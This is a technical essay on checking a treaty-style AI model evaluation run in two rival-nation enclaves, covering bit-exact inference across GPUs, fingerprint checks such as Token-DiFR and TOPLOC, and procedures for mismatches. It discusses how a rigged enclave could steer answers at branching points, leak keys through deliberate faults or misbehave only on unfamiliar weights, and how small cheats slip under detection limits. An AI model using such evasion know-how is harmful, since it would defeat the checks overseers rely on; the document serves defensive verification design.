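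DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models add very little overhead, according to Cankaya's account of its technical report. This is DeepSeek's own claim, but it suggests that much of the overhead elsewhere comes from poorly optimized kernels.

A machine that runs only the agreed test needs batch invariance less than a public service does, because it receives no outside requests and the two governments can fix the batch size in writing. Batch invariance would still be useful if the American GPUs had room for 64 questions at a time and the Chinese cards for only eight, because each machine could use its own batch size.

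LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, leaves the fast kernels in place and corrects their mistakes:

1. The GPU generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way.
2. It replays those tokens through the model in a single pass of fixed shape, so the reduction order is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, adds the token that the replay would have chosen next, and discards the rest.
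4. It replaces the intermediate results it had stored with those from the replay, and carries on.

The replay is fast because a GPU can process many known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. Gond and colleagues tested one eight-billion-parameter model on H100s. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the GPU recomputed at most 11 per cent of its tokens, and usually far fewer. The replay uses the H100's arithmetic, so a replay on a different chip could produce different tokens.

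Of existing systems, the commercial platform EigenAI is closest to the two-enclave test in how it checks results, because enclaves repeat an AI calculation and compare the outputs byte for byte. An operator runs a customer's request, signs the result and publishes an encrypted record. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a committee repeats the calculation inside enclaves and votes, and an operator whose output doesn't match loses a deposit.

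Alves and colleagues make the bytes match by holding constant everything that could affect them. Every machine uses the same model of GPU, the same driver and the same software package, identified by its hash. Their kernels add in a fixed pattern without atomic additions, and the customer's request includes the random seed. In their own tests, all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines matched and answers took only 1.8 per cent longer than with ordinary kernels, but no runs matched between an A100 and an H100.

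EigenAI therefore depends on identical hardware, which the two-enclave test cannot use. Two identical NVIDIA machines would produce results that match to the last bit, but both would rely on the same manufacturer's root key.

Labels such as "deterministic" also need checking. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program, by varying the batch, how the program divided a long prompt, and whether it reused earlier results. Most configurations passed every comparison with one Llama model, but all four failed in every category with Google's Gemma3-4B. In two of the four, dividing the prompt differently changed Gemma's output in all 90 comparisons.

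Vosti, their own program, comes with a machine-checked proof that none of these choices can affect the result. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models. It generated text between 1.4 and 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, though more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's ordinary mode. The proof of the main program is almost 65,000 lines long, but a large server can check it in under a minute, so two governments could each check it themselves. They would still have to trust the compiler and the GPU. Vosti also runs on only one GPU, and its guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware.

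Qin and colleagues point out that a program which always returned zero would satisfy their definition of determinism. Two enclaves could likewise produce matching results that are wrong, so each side should also run a public model whose scores it already knows.

### Making different chips produce the same bits

An obvious remedy is to calculate with higher precision. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores most weights in BF16 but calculates in 32 bits. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on three GPUs, at most 0.51 per cent of problems diverged on any benchmark.

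That would still be too many for a rule that requires identical text. Between an A100 and an L40S, LayerCast typically left a shift of 0.000018 nats. By the same formula, an average of about 0.45 answers in 1,000 would differ, so an honest test would have roughly a one in three chance of at least one mismatch. Cooper and colleagues also found no level of precision at which the changes stop. Reducing the rounding error tenfold makes changed tokens ten times rarer, but only exact agreement removes them.

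Their own method, ReproFuse, gets exact agreement in the linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic. It follows four rules:

1. Use only the standard's fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. Every GPU that follows the standard gets the same bits from it. This excludes the tensor cores.
2. Never let the software tune itself to the chip. When Cooper and colleagues allowed tuning, the three GPUs chose the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes.
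3. Divide each long sum at points that depend only on its length, and add the parts in a fixed order without atomic additions.
4. Keep the order independent of the batch size, up to 64 requests.

With these rules, the three GPUs produced identical bits in all seven test multiplications. The researchers then compared complete answers from three models on four benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, every answer was identical on all three GPUs. In the twelfth, one token differed in one problem, but the final answer was the same.

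ReproFuse doesn't yet control the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. That step caused the one difference, and it also left small differences in the scores behind the tokens. The A100 and L40S had identical score gaps at 98.4 per cent of positions, but each matched the H100 at only 9.6 per cent. Enclaves would almost always have agreed if they had hashed the written answers, but not if they had hashed the raw scores.

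The method ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The fairer comparison for a company is with its ordinary BF16 software, and the method is slower than that mainly because it doesn't use tensor cores. Cooper and colleagues found the standard's arithmetic 2.4 times slower than the tensor cores' TF32 mode for matrices typical of generating text, and 5.6 times slower for those typical of reading a prompt. BF16 is faster than TF32, so the gap with BF16 should be larger. The units that ReproFuse uses on an H100 peak at 51 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of what Gond and colleagues got from cuBLAS on the same kind of GPU. Large multiplications would therefore probably run at least ten times slower than usual. The slowdown should be smaller when the model generates text, because the GPU then spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

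The researchers had switched TF32 off in PyTorch, the framework they were using, but found that this had no effect on kernels written in Triton, the language they used for ReproFuse. The GPU still used TF32 unless they also turned it off for each operation. A reviewer who checked only the PyTorch setting would have thought the arithmetic was standard.

### Imitating one chip on another

Cankaya instead lets the NVIDIA chip round as it normally does. An emulator running entirely on an ordinary processor then reproduces each rounding step. The emulator needs the GPU model, the exact weights, the number of chips used, the software versions and the batch size.

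Cankaya built the emulator from other researchers' measurements of how tensor cores add. For NVIDIA's approximate functions, including exponentials, he ran every possible input through the hardware and recorded the outputs. He also listed which cuBLAS kernel each GPU selects for each matrix shape.

The emulator reproduced parts of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. The exception was passages under about 250 tokens on the H100, where cuBLAS sometimes uses proprietary kernels that the emulator doesn't cover. On an A100, the emulator also reproduced the complete model for short passages. Cankaya tested an H100 in confidential computing mode, which an American enclave would use, and got the same results as with the mode off.

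An emulator could let a Chinese enclave check an NVIDIA GPU's results without a matching accelerator. A Hygon processor could run the emulator inside a confidential virtual machine, and Chinese engineers could confirm the emulator's accuracy beforehand on NVIDIA GPUs they already own.

It would be slow. Cankaya hasn't published a measured speed, but estimates that emulation adds at least a factor of ten to the time an ordinary processor would need. Suppose that each question and its answer take 1,000 tokens, and that the model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token. The test then requires

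2 × 100 billion × 1 million = 2 × 10^17

operations. At the sustained speed Cankaya assumes for a top AMD server processor, 16 trillion operations a second, that takes about three and a half hours, or at least 34 hours with emulation. Several processors could share the questions.

That estimate assumes the answers already exist and the processor only has to check them. The emulator's published results come from passages the model read in one pass, and a GPU may use other kernels when the model generates text token by token. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya examined the code of one and expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

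### Small models and whole numbers

Intel with Hygon, the pair that looked most practical for a small model, would not need tensor cores or emulation. Both processors can run the same program file, and the standard fixes the result of each basic operation. The program would have to use only instructions that both processors have, divide the work the same way regardless of the number of cores, and include its own mathematical library. It would need its own library because many libraries choose their code based on the processor they are running on, which could change the reduction order.

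Alves and colleagues say that deterministic modes on ordinary processors are 10 to 100 times slower than GPUs. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the 1,000 questions need about 1.6 × 10^16 operations, or 16 minutes at the speed assumed above. A processor a tenth as fast, running code ten times less efficient, would take a little over a day. That is acceptable for a first trial, and using ordinary processors is probably the cheapest way to find out whether an American and a Chinese enclave can produce bit-for-bit identical results.

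Larger models could use integer arithmetic. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the available bits. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold more than 131,000 such products. The longest sum in Cooper and colleagues' tests had 14,336 products. NVIDIA's and Huawei's matrix units both accept 8-bit integers, so both could in principle produce identical sums at close to full speed.

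The steps between the multiplications are harder because they include exponentials, square roots and divisions. Engineers would have to replace these with integer formulas and specify every rounding. Storing the weights as integers isn't enough, since most software converts them back to fractions before multiplying. Cankaya found atomic additions in kernels of this kind.

Converting the model to integer arithmetic also changes it. A company could argue that the integer version was more dangerous than its product, or China could argue that it was less dangerous. Both sides would first need to compare the two versions on ordinary questions, and a close match on those would not guarantee a close match on the hazardous questions.

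### From NVIDIA to Huawei

All the exact matches between different accelerators described above are between NVIDIA products. Cooper and colleagues call agreement across makers an open problem. AMD's accelerators are the closest to a studied case. Other researchers have documented how AMD GPUs differ numerically from NVIDIA's and worked out how AMD's matrix units add. Cankaya expects emulation to work for those units but hasn't tried it. Success would show that the method can work across makers, but AMD is an American company, so China still wouldn't have a chip it could trust.

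Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between chips comes from the hardware. Alves and colleagues attribute it mainly to how software schedules the work, which would make chips from two makers easier to match, because software can be changed. One experiment by Cooper and colleagues suggests otherwise. They ran the same kernels with the same reduction order on the tensor cores of an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S results matched in all nine cases, but the H100 results matched neither in any of them. NVIDIA had changed the matrix instruction between generations, and fixing the reduction order in software couldn't compensate for that. A Huawei matrix unit probably differs from the H100's at least as much as the A100's does.

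The prospects for a pair of NVIDIA and Ascend accelerators are therefore uneven:

| Method | Tested on | Cost | Use for an NVIDIA–Ascend pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | One type of GPU at a time | About 20 per cent, or 24 to 36 per cent in SGLang | Lets each machine choose its own batch size |
| Check and rollback (LLM-42) | H100 | Up to 11 per cent of tokens recomputed | Could speed up a slower exact method |
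| Fixed stack (EigenAI) | H100; no match with A100 | 1.8 per cent more time | Makes each machine repeatable |
| Verified program (Vosti) | H200 | Slower than ordinary modes | Would prove each machine repeatable |
| Standard arithmetic in a fixed order (ReproFuse) | A100, L40S, H100 | Multiplications 2.4 to 5.6 times slower than TF32 | Could match if Ascend's general units follow the standard |
| Emulation on a processor | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | At least tenfold, by estimate | Lets a Chinese processor reproduce NVIDIA's bits |
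| Integer arithmetic | Not yet tried across makers | Conversion and retesting of the model | Could match at close to full speed |

ReproFuse's approach looks the most direct. Engineers would first have to confirm that the Ascend card's general arithmetic units round exactly as the standard requires, including for extremely small numbers, which some chips treat as zero. They would also need a compiler for the card that never rearranges a sum. The attention step and the exponentials would have to meet the same requirements, perhaps by using formulas built entirely from standard additions and multiplications.

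Cooper and colleagues' procedure would make a good first experiment. They generated the test matrices on an ordinary processor, copied the same bits to each GPU, and compared hashes of the results. A laboratory with one NVIDIA GPU and one Ascend card could do the same without any secret model.

If exact arithmetic proved slow on one machine, LLM-42's replay could help. The faster machine would draft each answer, and the slower one would replay the draft in the agreed arithmetic, keeping the tokens up to the first disagreement and correcting the rest. The final text would depend only on the replay, so a false draft could waste time but not change the answer. Gond and colleagues did not try this between two chips, and the slower machine would have to guard against the draft as one more input from a rival.

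Running the same kernels on both chips would carry the same risk as sharing one evaluation program. To limit that risk, the two sides could agree only on a written reduction order and have separate teams write the code. Different programs can follow the same order, as in DeepSeek's V4. Qin and colleagues describe its two attention kernels, which divide the work differently across the chip but produce identical bits.

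### Whether exact arithmetic costs too much

Engineers who doubt that bit-exact checking is practical argue that every part of the software, including vendors' closed code, has to be repeatable at once, and that any update can break this without anyone noticing. If a treaty required bit-exact checking across whole data centres, it would burden honest users as well as cheats, and serious work might move to unmonitored computers.

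The argument is much weaker for a single evaluation. Only the test would run slowly, and the company's customers would keep using its fastest software. At 1,000 tokens a question, the test comes to a million tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, handled about two trillion tokens a day, according to figures Cankaya cites. The test is one two-millionth of that, so making it a hundred times slower would be like adding one part in 20,000 to a day's traffic. Cankaya's results also suggest that repeatable inference is already normal on a fixed set-up.

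Updates remain a burden, but the two governments have to freeze the software anyway so that the measurements match. Before adopting each new version, they would rerun their practice questions on both machines. Some updates will pass; for example, moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on Cankaya's A100s.

Exact agreement becomes harder to achieve as tests become more realistic. A model that works for hours with a web browser or a laboratory simulator produces far more tokens, and both enclaves would need identical replies from every tool. Someone would have to record the replies and play them back, but the recording would have no reply if the model in the second enclave ran a different search.

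A test that retrains the model to draw out hidden abilities would be even harder to match across chips. Training works backwards through the network to adjust the weights, and some standard kernels for that step use atomic additions. Cankaya notes that deterministic replacements exist and that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. But his emulator and Cooper and colleagues' comparisons between GPUs cover only inference, so there is much less evidence that two enclaves retraining a model separately would produce matching copies.

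## Comparing the outputs and handling a mismatch

Nobody has yet made an American and a Chinese accelerator produce bit-for-bit identical outputs. Until someone does, two untampered machines will sometimes give different answers, so the two sides need a rule that allows for those differences but rejects ones caused by tampering. They also need a procedure for handling outputs that differ by more than the rule allows.

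### What to compare

The machines could compare anything from the numbers inside the model to the final verdict. The sizes below are for a million-token test, and the largest assumes a small model whose last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token.

| What the machines compare | Size | What it would tell a rival | What a cheat could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values | 8 gigabytes | Enough to work out some of the weights | Text that the model did not choose |
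| Tokens | 2 megabytes | The hazardous answers, and probably the questions | A cheaper or altered model that mostly writes the same text |
| The mark for each question | 1,000 bits | Which hazards the model understands | Altered answers that earn the same mark |
| Total score | 10 bits | How close the model came to the pass mark | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Almost nothing | Any change that leaves the verdict the same |

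A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last internal values by a final layer of weights. A rival who had the values and the scores for enough tokens could solve for that layer's weights.

Detailed output records are dangerous mainly if they leave the guarded room. Both enclaves already hold the weights and the questions, so exchanging full records would reveal little to either. Each enclave could commit to a hash of its record before the two exchange records and compare them token by token. Only "pass", "fail" or "no verdict" would then leave the room.

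*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching internal values show only that the model processed a text, not that it chose the words. A corrupt machine could write a wrong answer itself, run it through the real model and hand over the genuine values that result. A check that compares internal values therefore has to cover the choice of words too.

### Giving both machines the same text

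If both machines write freely, their texts usually part for good after the first different token. It is easier to let one machine write and have the other read:

1. The American machine writes an answer, using the agreed seed for its random choices.
2. The Chinese machine reads the question and the answer in a single pass, which gives it a score for every possible token at every position.
3. It adds the random numbers that the seed produces, and so finds the token it would have chosen at each position.
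4. Where its choice differs, it measures how far the American token fell short.

Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. The measurement is

gap = (s₁ + T × r₁) − (s₂ + T × r₂)

where s₁ and r₁ are the score and random number for the reader's own choice, s₂ and r₂ are those for the token the writer chose, and T is the temperature, a setting for how random the model's choices are. Suppose the Chinese machine's total is 12.31 for "toxin" and 12.29 for "poison", and the American machine wrote "poison". The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the American machine had written a word with a total of 7, the gap would be 5.31, and rounding would be a poor excuse.

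The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a limit set from honest runs. Reading a text is typically three to five times as fast as writing it, so checking would suit a slower Chinese card.

If only one machine writes the answer, both mark the same text, so their marks should never differ. But the machine that writes gains some freedom over what the answer says. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 2 per cent of tokens were "branching points", where rounding could tip the choice either way. A 500-token answer would have about ten. If each allowed two tokens, about 1,000 versions of the answer would pass the check, and a corrupt American machine could search for one that got the question wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often such a version exists.

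The seed could determine which machine writes each answer, so that a corrupt machine could steer only half of them. Or both machines could write every answer and check each other's. That takes more computation and produces two sets of marks, but neither government depends on text from its rival's machine.

### What the statistical checks catch

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts. They collected honest runs on two types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H200, then changed one thing at a time to test whether Token-DiFR detected the change. The results below are for the largest model (30 billion parameters), with the checker allowed to wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches. A value of 1 means the check separates honest from altered runs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

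| Change to the calculation | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits each | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 1,000 tokens per answer, 10,000 tokens is ten answers, so a company that used a cruder copy of its model for the whole test would very likely be caught. The temperature change went undetected because the pooled honest runs already varied so much. When the answers were generated and checked on the same type of GPU, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

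Results from GPUs of a single maker give some idea of how much harder it is to compare enclaves from rival makers. Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed fingerprints of the internal values. To detect the 8-bit change almost perfectly, they needed 0.28 bytes per token when both machines were H200s and 7.25 bytes when one was an A100. The two GPUs are only one or two generations apart, but the fingerprints had to be about 26 times larger.

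The two governments would also have to agree on which runs count as honest. On the largest model, a different but legitimate program on an H200 had an average gap of 0.06 from the reference run. Cutting the weights to 4 bits gave a smaller gap of 0.05, although it also produced more tokens that the reference would have ruled out. Karvonen and colleagues left the legitimate program out of their main pool of honest runs. Including it would widen the definition of "honest", which favours whoever plans to cheat.

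*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints only the 128 largest internal values in the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full values. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms or misses in their own tests, across several GPUs and three models. Karvonen and colleagues counter that TOPLOC's fixed limits miss small changes, such as storing the weights less precisely. With limits tuned to each case, both kinds of fingerprint caught 4-bit weights within a few tokens.

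None of these controlled tests used a Chinese chip. The nearest thing to a comparison across chipmakers is a small audit in which Karvonen and colleagues sent the same prompts to five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. The results from Groq, which designs its own chips, were close to their NVIDIA reference. This is encouraging, though Groq had no reason to deceive them.

Averages are also poor at detecting rare tampering. Karvonen and colleagues planted a bug that made 1 in 100 tokens a random pick from the model's top two. On the largest model, the average did not reveal the bug, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme gaps did so within 10,000 tokens. A cheat needs to change only the few words that determine an answer, so the two sides should agree beforehand on several statistics to run.

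Honest tokens can also produce extreme gaps. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens received the most suspicious score possible. At that rate, this test would produce 1,000 such tokens. They reduced the effect of these false alarms by also checking whether the token was among the model's top few candidates.

They wanted to stop a thief from hiding weights in a model's ordinary replies. They limited what a thief could hide to under 0.5 per cent of the 30-billion-parameter model's text, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. That would make stealing a large model take about 200 times as long. But half a per cent of a two-megabyte record is still about 10 kilobytes, enough for more than 300 decryption keys. Statistical checks can limit a hidden channel but can't close it, as Cankaya notes, so the text should stay in the room even when it passes them.

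### Setting a limit on disagreements

Suppose that both machines write and mark all 1,000 answers, and that rounding alone makes them disagree on 2 per cent of the marks. The 2 per cent is only an illustration. The expected number of disagreements is then 20, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4

If the two sides accept up to 35 disagreements, fewer than one honest test in a thousand will set off the alarm.

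Suppose the American enclave is corrupt and turns 15 correct answers into wrong ones. The total rises to about 35, so the tampered result stays under the limit slightly more than half the time.

The direction of the disagreements is more revealing. Rounding should favour neither machine, so in an honest test about 10 questions would be right only on the American machine and about 10 only on the Chinese one. With the cheat, 10 would be right only on the American machine and 25 only on the Chinese one. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either machine, the probability that 25 or more of the 35 would favour the Chinese one is 0.008, or about once in 120 tests.

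If the direction test is set to give a false alarm once in 100 tests, the two checks together would catch this cheat roughly 70 per cent of the time. They would catch a smaller cheat less often. For example, flipping eight marks typically gives a split of 10 and 18, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven 9 per cent of the time. Honest chips could also produce an uneven split if one of them rounds in a way that slightly weakens the model, so engineers would have to measure the normal split first.

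How much a cheat gains from 15 false marks depends on how the two sides combine the two sets of marks. If disputed questions count as wrong, a compromised American enclave can lower the official score by 15, and if they count as correct, a compromised Chinese enclave can raise it by 15. Averaging the two scores halves the effect.

It is safer to keep the scores separate and give a verdict only if both fall on the same side of the pass mark. Someone who controls one enclave can then prevent a verdict but not cause a false one. The limit on disagreements is only an alarm.

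### A score close to the pass mark

Keeping the scores apart has a cost when the model's score is close to the pass mark. With 20 honest disagreements, each machine's score varies around the same average with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The chance that two honest machines reach opposite verdicts is then:

| Distance of the average score from the dividing line | Chance of opposite verdicts |
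|---|---|
| 0 marks | 50 per cent |
| 2 marks | 39 per cent |
| 5 marks | 11 per cent |
| 10 marks | 0.2 per cent |

Asking more questions narrows this band. With 4,000 questions, a distance of 5 marks becomes 20 while the standard deviation only doubles, so the chance of opposite verdicts falls from 11 per cent to 0.2 per cent. China would have to write the extra questions in advance and keep them secret.

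A company that expected to fail might aim for this band on purpose. The agreement should therefore say what happens if the extra questions don't settle whether the model passed. The cautious choice would be to count the model as failed. Under that rule, the company would know before the test that it needed to clear the pass mark by ten or more.

### After a mismatch

No published procedure covers a dispute between an American and a Chinese enclave. The following one uses parts that exist elsewhere:

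1. Preserve the evidence. Both machines stay powered and guarded, and both sides keep the signed commitments from the test.
2. Compare the inputs, down to the exact tokens that each machine received.
3. Rerun the disputed questions on both machines.
4. Find the first step at which the two calculations differ.
5. Repeat that step on a third machine.
6. If the cause is still unclear, call in inspectors to examine the hardware.

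Checking inputs comes early because it takes little work and is often enough to explain a mismatch. Cooper and colleagues found a changing date in a prompt template, and its effects could have been mistaken for a hardware fault. The clue was that answers also differed between runs with different seeds, although the program always took the top-scoring token and the seed should have had no effect. In the audit of public services, two providers differed from the reference partly because they used an older template with an older system prompt.

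The reruns separate random faults from repeatable ones, as the practice runs did before the test. If each machine gives the same output every time but the two machines' outputs still differ, the cause is their software, their arithmetic or deliberate tampering.

Each enclave stores a hash of its answer so far after every token, which lets the engineers find the first token that differs. If the hashes after token 500 match, the first difference comes later; otherwise, it is at or before token 500. Each comparison halves the range, so ten are enough for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The engineers then give both machines the same text up to that token and search the model's layers in the same way, which takes seven more comparisons for a model of 100 layers. If the machines don't normally match bit for bit, every layer will differ slightly, so the engineers look for the first layer where the difference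 is larger than in honest trials. This is less reliable.

The disputed calculation is now small. One number in a layer is often the sum of a few thousand products, which a simple computer can calculate from a few thousand weights. If both machines are meant to use standard arithmetic in an agreed order, any processor that follows the standard can be used to check which was wrong. If the American machine uses NVIDIA's own rounding, Cankaya's emulator could supply the correct bits for it, but not for the Chinese machine.

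In EigenAI (Alves et al.), a committee repeats the whole request instead of searching for the step where the runs diverged, and accepts the original answer if at least two-thirds of its members get the same bytes. This is simpler, but it requires identical GPUs that everyone trusts. EigenAI also has "light audits", separate from formal challenges, in which a few members repeat a request and nobody faces a penalty. The two governments could usefully copy these audits, since engineers will report odd results more readily if a report isn't an accusation.

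### Who supplies the third machine

A neutral country could own and guard the third machine, but that wouldn't change the root of trust. An Intel server in Brazil would still depend on Intel's key, and a Hygon server would depend on Hygon's. Few AI chipmakers are outside both blocs. Graphcore is a British company owned by Japan's SoftBank, and Beijing might not regard either country as neutral.

Searching for the first step where the two runs differ makes this shortage less serious, because only one sum then has to be repeated. The machine that repeats it doesn't need to be an accelerator, hold the whole model or have an enclave. Each side could bring its own simple computer, a neutral state could bring another, and all three could do the sum in front of witnesses.

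The third machine should judge only the disputed step, not the model. If it could cast a deciding vote on the verdict, two matching verdicts out of three would be enough whenever the first two machines disagreed. An attacker who controlled one enclave and the third machine could then decide the verdict by causing a mismatch. It is better to use the third machine to identify the faulty enclave, then replace that enclave and run the test again. A model would still need the same verdict from both sides' hardware.

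### Vetoes and deliberate faults

Under a two-of-two rule, either side can repeatedly block a result by spoiling its own machine's answer. Penalising the side whose machine was wrong could deter this, but it would also give the host a reason to cause faults in its rival's machine, which may be possible by overheating the machine or disturbing its power supply.

The agreement could require each side to supply a sealed spare device within a few days of any fault. If China missed the deadline, its hold on the model's release would lapse, and if the American side missed it, the model would be treated as having failed the evaluation. Neither side could then delay a test for long without openly walking away from it, though both would need to keep several spares.

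Deliberate faults can also carry information out of the room, so the two sides need to fix how many they will tolerate. Suppose that trials show honest pairs failing to match in 2 per cent of tests. In 20 tests, three or more mismatches would then occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, and two would be a reasonable limit. A rigged Chinese enclave that stayed within it could choose to spoil no test, any one of the 20 or any two of them. That makes

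1 + 20 + 190 = 211

possible patterns, which can convey just under eight bits. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take more than 600 tests to leak.

Investigating a mismatch could leak far more than the nature of the fault. If each mismatch notice named the disputed question, a rigged machine could send about ten extra bits by choosing which question to spoil. If inspectors carried a disputed 500-token answer out of the room, it could contain about 8,500 bits, enough for 33 keys of 256 bits each. Inspectors should therefore work inside the room and take out only a finding in agreed words, such as "memory fault, Chinese machine".

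### Error or malice

A replay can show which machine was wrong, but not why. Random memory faults are unrelated to the subject of a question, so wrong answers that cluster on questions about pathogens, or that all push the score in one direction, suggest intent. If a fault disappears when engineers move the same software to a spare machine, that points to the hardware. If the fault persists, that points to the software, and someone can read the code to look for the cause. Inspectors can add evidence from seals, cameras and power records.

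A careful attacker would avoid such patterns, perhaps by changing a single answer when the score was already near the pass mark. Investigators may never find the cause of one such mismatch. Records of many tests are more informative, because an attacker who wants a particular outcome would have to keep benefiting from apparent accidents.

Repeated testing also produces more false accusations. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest tests has an 18 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a run of 20. "Anytime-valid" statistical methods keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed however often someone looks at the results. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies them to detecting the theft of model weights, and they would also suit a long series of paired tests.

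### Trials before anyone relies on the pair

Most of the figures above are assumptions that two governments could replace with measurements. They would need three kinds of trial.

Known-answer runs use models whose scores both sides already know. To test the verdict as well as the score, these runs should include some models well below the pass mark, some well above it and a few close to it.

Repeated runs without interference measure how often the pair normally disagrees. They should cover different cards, different days and at least one run past midnight. The results would replace the assumed rate of 2 per cent and show whether the disagreements usually go in the same direction.

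Planting faults in some of the runs shows what the checks miss. Karvonen and colleagues' list of faults is a good start: less precise weights, compressed intermediate results, a wrong seed, a changed temperature and occasional random tokens. The two sides should add a substituted model and 15 marks changed in the same direction. Each side should plant faults without telling the other's engineers which runs contain them.

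They can also use the formula for random spot checks to work out how many trials they need. If a share p of cases is bad, the chance that n checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, so after n clean checks they can be 95 per cent confident that the bad share is below about 3/n. At the same confidence level, 300 honest runs without a false alarm would put the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, and catching all of 60 planted faults would put the miss rate for faults of that kind below 5 per cent.

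The rule can be falsely reassuring when it is applied to spot checks of individual answers. Even if a sample of 300 answers contains no false marks, nearly ten could remain among the unchecked answers. When the score is within that margin of the pass mark, the machines should check every answer.

The rule also fails if the cheat can predict the checks. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, used TOPLOC to check their work. Contributors didn't know which pieces the organisers would check, and the organisers penalised bad work, so contributors had an incentive to be honest throughout.

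Hiding a trial from a rigged enclave is harder, because the enclave can detect which model it is running. It could work correctly with every public model and misbehave only when given unfamiliar weights. Some trials should therefore use secret models that the company has retired and could accept losing, under exactly the same procedure as a real test.
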